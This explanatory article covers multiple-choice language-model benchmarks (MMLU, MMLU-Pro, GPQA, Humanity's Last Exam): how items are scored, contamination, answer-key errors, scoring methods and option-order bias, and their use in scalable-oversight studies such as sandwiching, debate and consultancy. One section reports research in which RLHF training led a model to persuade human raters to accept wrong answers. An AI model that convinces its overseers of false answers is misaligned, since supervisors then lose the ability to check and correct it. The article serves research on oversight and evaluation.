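# Multiple-choice benchmarks of language model knowledge and their use in oversight studies

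## Multiple-choice tests and the supervision of stronger models

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, used to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. MMLU, for example, is a collection of exam-style questions that run from high-school to professional level. Since about 2022, researchers have also used such questions to study whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In these studies, the person's score matters more than the model's. Someone who does not know the answer talks to a model, or reads an argument between two models, and then chooses an answer, which researchers check against the answer key.

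### Items, keys and scores

Take an invented question:

Which planet takes the longest time to turn once on its axis?

- A. Mercury
- B. Venus
- C. Jupiter
- D. Neptune

Test writers call the question and its four answers together an item. The question itself is the stem, and the answers are the options. Venus, which takes about 243 Earth days to rotate once, is the key, the option that counts as correct. The other three are distractors. Mercury is a good distractor because it also rotates slowly (about 59 days), so a person who half remembers the subject may well choose it. Jupiter is a weak one because it rotates in about ten hours.

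NBME (2021), the board that develops questions for US medical licensing exams, gives the usual rules in its guide for item writers. All the options should fit on a single scale from worst to best, and experts should agree on which is best, but the distractors need not be wholly false. A person who knows the subject should usually be able to answer with the options covered.

Multiple-choice tests need expert judgement only when the questions and answer key are written. Once the writers have chosen B as the correct answer, a short program can check thousands of responses against it at almost no cost. An essay on planetary rotation would need a grader who knows some astronomy, and two such graders might give it different marks. Multiple-choice grading is objective in the sense that every grader gives the same answer the same mark, although if the key is wrong, they all repeat the error.

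A test-taker who knows nothing will also get some items right. With k options, the accuracy expected from random guessing (the chance level) is 1/k: 25% with four options and 50% with two. To put tests with different numbers of options on one scale, researchers can rescale accuracy p so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$\text{chance-corrected accuracy} = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

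Corrected for chance, an accuracy of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47 with four options and (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20 with two. This matters especially for oversight studies, because many of them reduce four-option questions to two options.

The formula assumes that a test-taker knows the answers to a fraction c of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. That person's accuracy is c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the expression above. But real test-takers can also have partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out Jupiter and Neptune but cannot choose between Mercury and Venus will be right half the time on such items, and the formula counts part of that as full knowledge. The corrected figure is therefore safer to treat as a common scale than as the share of answers a person knows.

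Scores also carry sampling error, since the items are only a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n items as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 75% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 66.5% to 83.5%. The interval is about 17 points wide even though the test meets NBME's recommendation of 100 or more items for a reproducible score.

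A comparison of two scores is less certain than either score alone. Suppose people score 65% alone and 75% with a model's help, on two different sets of 100 items. The two standard errors combine to about 6.4 points, and the interval for the 10-point gain runs from roughly −3 to +23, which includes zero. Miller recommends using the same items in both conditions and analysing the difference item by item. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, the interval in this example narrows to about +1 to +19. Models can easily be tested on the same items in both conditions, but a person who has answered an item with help cannot then answer it fresh without help, so human studies have to use different people or different items.

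The formula assumes that items are independent, but when several questions concern one passage, a test-taker who misreads it tends to miss them together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) advise against intervals of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommend Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones. For a score of 98 out of 100, for example, the simple interval extends past 100%.

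### The oversight problem

Developers rely on human judgement to train and check language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This method has worked well for making models useful, but it depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true from false, the training rewards answers for sounding true, even when they are false.

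In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) place this failure at the end of a progression of tasks. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. There are other tasks a person cannot perform but can still judge. For example, a person can see whether a robot did a backflip without knowing how to make it do one. The last group is tasks where answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided, so the person's ratings are no longer a good guide to quality.

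Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, produced the failure in an experiment. They used RLHF to train a small model, Llama 2 7B, on questions about long passages. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, and people then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but people approved its answers more often, by 6 or 9 percentage points depending on the reward model. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. With the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than chance.

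That model is weak by current standards and three minutes is a short time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism requires only a difference between what is right and what looks right to the rater. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) summarises similar findings by Zhou and colleagues across several model families. Models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, and people overlooked some of the errors, particularly on hard questions. Developers can have another model do some of the rating, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes machine labels as potentially brittle and human labels as expensive.

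Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to ability, describing the task as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills involved. Scalable oversight remains largely a research topic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

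### Sandwiching, and the answer key in place of experts

The problem is hard to study because an experimenter needs supervisors who cannot tell whether the model is right, but also needs some way to find out. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this called sandwiching, an idea that *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell. The experimenter picks a task on which the model does better than one group of people and worse than another.

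Bowman and colleagues developed the proposal by defining three roles. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge, but does not reliably apply it as people want. The experts can do the task and can judge anyone else's work on it. The non-experts have to get dependable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts check the result only at the end.

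Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. The experiment would lose its point without the ban on expert help, because people supervising a model that outperforms every expert would have nobody to ask.

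The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task properly, revising their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' review to change the method of supervision, then run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any version of the method is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. They hope to end up with a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without an outer loop to correct them.

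Experts are scarce and their time is expensive. Bowman and colleagues observed that an experimenter can leave them out on a task such as multiple-choice question answering, because the answer key already records their judgement. The experimenter scores the non-experts' final answers against the key instead of having experts review them. They tried this simplified design on MMLU and on QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long passages, in the first sandwiching-style experiment on these benchmarks. Wen and colleagues also relied on a QuALITY key. Without it, they would have seen only that people preferred the trained model's answers.

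With an answer key in place of experts, experiments can grow far beyond what a panel of specialists could review. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also replaced the human non-experts with weaker models, and covered nine tasks with 128 questions each in about five million model calls. Multiple-choice questions also come with wrong answers, called distractors, for someone to defend. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one, while Michael and colleagues kept the wrong option that earlier annotators had most often picked as the best distractor, which should make the choice harder.

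Replacing experts with an answer key loses some information. A key records which option is right, but experts could also show how well the model performs under good supervision, which is the standard of comparison in the full design. A key also can't be used to grade work that has no single right answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), in which non-experts steer a model as it writes software requirements, keeps a separate expert evaluator. Bowman and colleagues considered the answer key a reasonable way to start despite the loss, and expected researchers to bring the experts back as it became clearer which techniques showed promise.

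### Debate and consultancy

Oversight experiments with fixed answer options differ mainly in who argues for which answer. In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate because they hypothesized that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In consultancy, the experimenter assigns a single advocate an answer to argue for, and the judge asks the advocate questions. The assigned answer is typically wrong in half of cases. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge depends on one unreliable expert whom nobody contradicts.

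In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would itself give, so the judge hears a case for a wrong answer only when the model is wrong.

In the planet item, for example, a consultant defending Mercury can truthfully point out that sunrises are about 176 Earth days apart on Mercury and only about 117 on Venus. A judge who knows no astronomy may well accept this. In a debate, the advocate for Venus would reply that the question is about rotation on the axis, not sunrises, and the judge could confirm what the question is about by rereading the stem.

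*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer to consultancy. Open consultancy is probably the closer match, since chatbots aren't assigned the wrong answer half the time, but it makes the judge's accuracy harder to interpret. If the model is right on 90% of items, a judge who accepts every answer it argues for will score 90% in open consultancy and 50% in consultancy with even odds, without distinguishing good arguments from bad ones in either.

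## MMLU: exam questions as a measure of knowledge

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) became the standard knowledge test for language models in the early 2020s. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because earlier tests were becoming too easy. Models reached human-level scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within about a year, and then on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE. These tests mostly covered language skills. Models train on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know how much specialised knowledge they learn from this text.

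### Construction and human baselines

Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free sources on the web. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which US universities use in admissions, or for the US medical licensing exams. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The questions cover 57 subjects, some at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology has questions like those in the American Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology has practice questions for a licensing exam. Every question has four options. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject.

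In the standard procedure, the model reads a line naming the subject, then five questions from that subject with their answers, and then the question it has to answer, followed by the word "Answer:". The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and count the likeliest letter as its choice. Scoring a model by its answer letter in this way is called letter scoring. The five examples are the same for every model. They show the format but are far too few to teach a subject, so the score should depend on what the model learned in its earlier training. (Small changes to the prompt or to the order of the options can also move scores, as the next section explains.)

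The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, or about 25% after correction for chance. The three smaller versions scored close to 25% before correction, no better than guessing. The largest version scored 69% on US Foreign Policy but only 26% on College Chemistry.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human figures for comparison. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored 34.5%, which is 13% after correction for chance. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without having experts sit the test. They combined 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for the medical licensing exams) with educated guesses where no such score was available.

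The expert figure therefore describes a hypothetical team with a top candidate for each of the 57 subjects, and no single person would score close to it. The figure is partly guesswork, so a model that scores 91% has not clearly beaten the experts, although people have often read such scores that way.

### What a score can reflect

A model may choose the right letter because it remembers the fact, works out the answer, finds a clue in the options, or has seen the question before. These explanations are hard to distinguish using only the percentage of correct answers, but researchers have some evidence on each.

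MMLU seems to depend more on recall than on reasoning. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were sciences that need mathematics or calculation. GPT-3 could recite the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, yet it gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that it learned facts more readily than procedures. Later models reason much better, but *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported that most of them still did better on MMLU when they answered directly than when they first reasoned step by step. This is roughly what one would expect if most questions call for a remembered fact.

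The mathematics subjects are an exception. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) cites a public leaderboard on which OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 84% on MMLU but only 48% on High School Mathematics and 51% on College Mathematics. That leaderboard accepts only a letter as the answer, so the model cannot write out its working. GPT-4o did well on a sample of the same kinds of questions when Chang and colleagues let it answer in its own words. A low score on these subjects may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the model's mathematical ability.

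Test-taking skill is the ability to find the correct answer without fully understanding the question, for example by ruling out options that sound wrong. Wang and colleagues suspected that three incorrect options are too few to prevent this. Researchers can test for it by showing the options without the question, and a later section reports the results.

The last possibility, memorised items, has received the most attention. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is hard to avoid with MMLU because the students took the questions from public web pages. A model could have been trained on many of them even if its developers had removed every copy of the benchmark itself. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows one MMLU question that appears almost word for word, with its answer, in the training data of Meta's Llama models.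 Another appears without its options or answer, which is less serious but could still help a model.

Most developers keep their training data secret, so Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, devised a test that does not need it. They hid one wrong option and asked the model to fill it in, given the question, the correct answer and the other wrong options. Subject knowledge can lead a model to the correct answer, but there are usually many possible wrong ones, so a model that produces the exact wording of the hidden option was probably trained on the question. For a question about which option is not a non-state actor that threatens the United States, where the correct answer is China, ChatGPT correctly filled in the hidden option, "Drug traffickers".

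Deng and colleagues first removed items whose hidden option would be easy to infer, such as those with yes-or-no answers or very similar options. On the remaining MMLU items, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option word for word 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, their rates were 12% and 10%. As a check, Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, and its rate rose to nearly 100%.

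Two smaller open models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, scored 0% and 1% on MMLU, but they may still have seen the items. Deng and colleagues noticed that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer whatever the instructions said, so some may have misunderstood the task.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, repeated the test with six newer models on 513 MMLU items. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly 14.2% of the time. The headline figure is that 72.5% of items were memorised, but Reddy M and Karmakar count an item as memorised if the model produces half the words of the hidden option or restores a single missing word in the question, and language models are good at guessing a missing word from its context. The 14.2% is better evidence of memorisation, though they kept all 513 items, apparently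 including the easily inferred kind that Deng and colleagues removed.

The problem persists in newer models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the hidden-option test to three models, and all three guessed hidden options more often on existing benchmarks, including part of MMLU-Pro, than on newly written questions.

None of these tests measures how many points contamination adds, because a model can remember a distractor and still know the subject. Rewording the questions comes closer to measuring this, since a model that relies on memorised wording should do worse. When Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the rewrite also described key names and terms indirectly.

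These drops are hard to interpret. With 100 questions, each model's score has a standard error of up to 5 points, and GPT-4o gained 9 points on the reworded questions. Rewriting can also make a question harder or change its answer. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29% on the original questions, which is so low for a strong reasoning model that the researchers' program may have misread its answers. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, but this figure is more an assumption than a measurement, because they get it by multiplying accuracy by the share of items they found on the web (13.8%) and then by a fixed factor of 0.4.

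Another approach is to build a new test. For *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from the web and cut them to 20,000. They reworded the questions, shuffled the options and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". They published half of the questions and kept the other half secret. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the secret half, compared with 88.0% on MMLU.

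Contamination probably explains only part of this 15-point gap, because Zhao and colleagues also chose harder questions. Nearly a third of MMLU items fall below level 4 on their ten-level difficulty scale, and they centred the new test on level 6. The changes in ranking are better evidence of contamination. Llama 3.3 70B scored 86.3% on MMLU to Qwen2.5 72B's 85.3%, but was almost 3 points behind it on the new test. Some models may have gained more than others from questions they had already seen, although the harder questions could also have changed the order.

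### Errors in the answer key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random items from each of the 57 subjects, or 5,700 in all. For each item, the expert first decided whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. The experts also traced items to their original source where they could.

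Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the items they checked. Because the subjects differ in size, they weighted the results and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU items contain errors. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the items and a wrong answer key in about a third. Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry both had errors in more than 20%.

Many of the errors look like copying accidents. In College Chemistry, when a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes became option A and the real option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an equation 16 that isn't included. The answer key for another item lists sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

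These errors limit how high a score can usefully go. Suppose that a share e of the items is flawed. A perfect test-taker answers all the sound items correctly, and on the flawed ones happens to agree with the key a fraction r of the time:

$$\text{score of a perfect test-taker} = (1 - e) + e\,r$$

With e = 0.0649, the perfect test-taker scores 93.5% if r is 0, 95.1% if r is one quarter (the rate for blind guessing), and 96.8% if r is one half. An r of one half is possible because some flawed items are only unclear, and their key may still be the most sensible choice. Above some point in this range, a higher score indicates that the model agrees with the key's mistakes, not that it knows more.

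Flawed items also make lower scores less precise. A model that scores 90% on the whole test may have answered anywhere from 89% of the sound items correctly, if it matched the key on every flawed item, to 96%, if it matched on none. In Virology, a perfect test-taker who matched the key on a quarter of the flawed items would score only 57%. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% in Virology, but between 86% and 93% on its sound items.

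Gema and colleagues also showed that removing flawed items changes the ranking of models. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first. However, only 43 items remained, and its score of 93% was one question ahead of the 91% scored by the models in fifth place. The audit is stronger evidence that Virology scores are unreliable than that any particular model should rank first.

In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues took this as a possible sign of memorisation, since knowledge of the subject should not lead a model to choose a wrong answer that the key marks as correct. The result is suggestive, but some of the flawed questions may be merely unclear rather than wrongly keyed.

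A wrong answer key does more harm in an oversight study, because a person who correctly rejects the model's answer is marked wrong. Chang and colleagues, who had people answer MMLU questions with a chatbot's help, used the audit to avoid this. Between 92% and 99% of the items in their five chosen subjects had passed it. They then ran another model, OpenAI's o1, on the items and checked by hand the ones it got wrong.

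### MMLU-Pro and GPQA

By mid-2024 the leading models were scoring 86% to 87% on MMLU. Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro to better distinguish between them. They ran eight small models on MMLU and discarded the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added harder problems, mainly in science and mathematics, from a website of worked solutions and two existing collections. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to bring the number of options up to ten.

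This method carries its own risk of errors. Models tend to fail on items with a wrong key, so discarding the items they get right leaves a higher share of flawed ones. A model asked to write six more wrong answers may also write a correct one by accident. Human experts therefore reviewed the items, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag distractors that might be correct. Among the questions from MMLU alone, they found 350 wrong answer keys and 1,953 distractors that were correct. The finished test has 12,032 questions. Because the reviewers removed bad distractors, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, and the average is 9.47.

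GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 87.4% on MMLU. Fewer lucky guesses explain little of the difference. Correcting for chance, assuming ten options per MMLU-Pro question, gives scores of 70% and 83%, which narrows the gap only from 15 points to 14. MMLU-Pro's questions are harder and need more reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of its mistakes and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. MMLU-Pro also separated models better, with GPT-4o leading GPT-4 Turbo by 9 points, compared with 1 point on MMLU.

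Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. It keeps the four-option format, but specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, aiming for ones that a clever outsider could not answer even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with a PhD in the field, or studying for one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they later recognised. It reports a score of 34% for skilled non-experts, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

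GPQA is close to a ready-made sandwiching task. After correction for chance, experts score 53% and non-experts 12%, and both figures come from people who took the test. Non-experts supervising a model on these questions cannot easily look up the answers, so the experimenter can be fairly sure that any improvement comes from the model or the method of supervision.

Most evaluators use a subset called GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the answer key more trustworthy but complicates the human baselines, because the expert checkers have a perfect score on Diamond by construction. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, attributes the 65% and 34% to the 198 Diamond questions on its *All evaluations* page, although those figures describe GPQA as a whole. The UK AI Security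 Institute's *GPQA* page gives an expert baseline of 69.7%. Whether a model has passed "expert level" on Diamond therefore depends on which baseline one uses, at least for models that score around 70%.

The answer key has held up fairly well. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a new group of experts, most with a PhD in the relevant field, worked through the 198 Diamond questions. They disagreed with the key on seven, which *FindTheFlaws* marks as unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses statistics to find items where the pattern of models' answers suggests the key is wrong. It flags six of the 165 GPQA items it covers. Both rates are about 3.5%, roughly half the estimate for MMLU. If all seven disputed keys are wrong, a perfect test-taker who matches none of them would score 96.5%.

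### Scores and replacements in late 2026

The best models have now reached about that level. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The top score equals nine mistakes on 198 questions, about seven of which have disputed answer keys. The first and third models are less than two questions apart, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order means little. LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, which collects scores from other sources, lists 96.4% for a version of Gemini 4 in an October 2026 run by the research group Epoch AI.

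GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, but the best models now score well above the human experts. A sandwiching experiment needs experts who can do better than the model, so researchers can still use GPQA with weaker models. They can also assign a strong model a wrong answer to defend, but then they have to rely on the stored answer key because a typical expert could no longer correct the model.

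Independent evaluators have largely stopped using these tests to compare new models. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score, in January 2026, as VentureBeat reported. By then the best models had passed 90% on it. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It also doubled the weight of private test material to 40% of the index to make the results harder for laboratories to game. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models and keeps the old results as an archive.

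GPQA Diamond is still used in some places. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists it among the 59 tests behind its capabilities index. The index covers models back to 2023, so an old test remains useful because it can separate weaker models. The UK AI Security Institute also keeps GPQA Diamond in its public collection of tests.

Chang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had reported MMLU results for every language model they released. Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA scores mostly agreed with its independent runs. Settings can affect scores more than who runs the test. In the UK institute's runs of December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% in 70 minutes, while GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in about two minutes, probably because it did much less reasoning.

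Humanity's Last Exam, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the main successor to MMLU as a test of academic knowledge. According to Epoch AI, it has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Like GPQA's questions, they are meant to require graduate-level or highly specialised knowledge and to be hard to answer with a quick web search. Only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, according to Scale Labs, and 14% require the model to read a diagram or figure.

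Harder questions are also harder to check. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, someone who answered every question correctly would score only about 70% in those subjects. *HLE-Verified* (2026) responded to such problems with a systematic audit and a revised set of questions.

HLE-Diamond, a separate refined version from 2026, has taken the place of MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, lists it among the nine tests in the current version of the Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10%, and the two older tests are absent. Artificial Analysis describes HLE-Diamond as a set of 1,000 open-ended questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks it against the reference answer. An experimenter who wants to stage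 a debate over one of these questions therefore has to find a plausible wrong answer first.

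## Scoring methods and the order of the options

A model's MMLU score depends on both what the model knows and how the evaluator turns its output into a choice. Letter scoring uses either the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters or the letter it writes out. Two other methods are also common. In cloze scoring, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. In free-text scoring, the model sees the options and answers in its own words, and a program or another model extracts its choice.

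### One item under three methods

Take the earlier item about which planet turns most slowly on its axis, with Venus as the key. The probabilities below are invented.

In letter scoring, the model reads the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". It then assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose A (Mercury) gets 0.36, B (Venus) gets 0.31, and C and D get 0.05 each. The remaining 0.23 goes to tokens such as "The", which the evaluator ignores. A has the highest probability of the four letters, so it counts as the model's answer, which is wrong. The model had to answer immediately, without a chance to compare the rotation times first.

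In cloze scoring, the model reads the question and "Answer:" without the options. Suppose it gives Jupiter a probability of 0.20 as the next word, Venus 0.15, Mercury 0.12 and Neptune 0.04. The model is wrong again, but this time its recorded answer is Jupiter. A wrong name can be a likely continuation because it is common in similar text.

Most options are longer than one token. The probability of a whole option is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so evaluators usually average over the T tokens of the option:

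$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Averaging an option's log-probability over its tokens can change which option is selected. For example, an option whose two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a total probability of 0.10, so it scores below a one-token option at 0.15. With averaging, the two-token option scores higher, because the geometric mean of its token probabilities is √0.10, or about 0.32.

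In free-text scoring, the model might write that Mercury takes about 59 days and Venus about 243, conclude that the answer is B, and be marked correct. If it had instead opened with "A common guess is Mercury, but the answer is B", a program that looks for the first standalone letter from A to D would have recorded the opening word "A" as the model's answer.

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letter and cloze scoring on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letter scoring and 40.1% with cloze scoring, or 51% and 20% after correction for chance. Many exam questions ask which of several statements is true, and these are hard to answer under cloze scoring because the prompt does not list the statements.

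The result reverses on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. The averages there were 34.4% with letter scoring and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze scoring suits this task because it resembles training, in which models learn to continue a text. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps, but even ten examples often did not close them.

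### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributed the difference to the leaderboard and Meta using different programs to score the same questions.

Hugging Face ran three MMLU scoring programs on a set of models. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a program from Stanford, gave credit only if the model's output was the correct letter. A model whose most likely next token was some other word got no credit, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three. The program used for Hugging Face's leaderboard, written by the non-profit EleutherAI, showed the options but compared the probabilities of whole answers,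 each with its letter and full text.

LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's program. The ranking also changed. Falcon 40B was about 8 points behind LLaMA 65B under the original code but 4 points ahead on the leaderboard. The weakest models scored higher with EleutherAI's program, where Falcon 7B got 35.0%, compared with 25.4%, which is chance level, under the original code. So no fixed correction could have converted one kind of score into another. An update to EleutherAI's program soon brought its scores into line with those from the original code.

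Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a similar discrepancy for a Gemini model, for which Google reported 71.8% and outside researchers 65.2%, both with five examples in the prompt. It also says that developers often publish too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

### Why the order of the options matters

Even with a fixed scoring method, a model may change its answer when the same options appear in a different order. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks from reordering alone.

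One proposed cause of models' sensitivity to option order is a preference for certain letters. Zheng and colleagues found that models give some answer letters extra probability regardless of which option they label. Another proposed cause is a preference for a position, such as the first slot, regardless of its label. Researchers have to change the labels to distinguish the two, because A always comes first in an ordinary test.

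*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) replaced the Latin letters in legal questions with Cyrillic ones or digits, which barely changed the positions the models tended to choose. The study calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". However, its position tests hid the question, so the models had little else to base a choice on, and the balance between position and label might differ in a normal test. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, reviews the dispute and favours the letters as the explanation. The cause probably varies between models.

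A preference for a letter or a position matters most when the model is uncertain. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order effects arise when a model is uncertain among its top two or three choices, and Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found support for this across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options. When they compared an item whose answer changed with the order to one whose answer did not, the changed item had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. This fits an account in which uncertainty determines whether an answer changes and the letter or position preference determines which option replaces it, though it does not prove that uncertainty causes the changes.

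### Flip rate and recall across positions

To measure order sensitivity, researchers usually rotate the options. The planet item appears first as Mercury, Venus, Jupiter, Neptune, then as Neptune, Mercury, Venus, Jupiter, continuing until each planet has appeared in each position once. The flip rate is the share of items for which the model does not choose the same option in every rotation. Researchers compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters, so a model that answers A under all four rotations has chosen four different planets and counts as flipping. A model that chooses Mercury every time does not count as flipping, even though its answer is always wrong.

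Accuracy limits the flip rate. An item can flip only if the model answers it wrongly in at least one rotation, so with k options and an average accuracy of p across the rotations, the flip rate cannot exceed k(1 − p). A model with 95% accuracy on four-option items can flip on at most 20% of them. Some of the apparent stability of strong models is therefore a result of their accuracy.

The second measure shows whether accuracy depends on where the key stands. The recall for a position is the share of items that the model gets right when the key is in that position. The standard deviation of recall (RStd) is the spread of these figures around their mean:

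$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j - \bar{r})^2}$$

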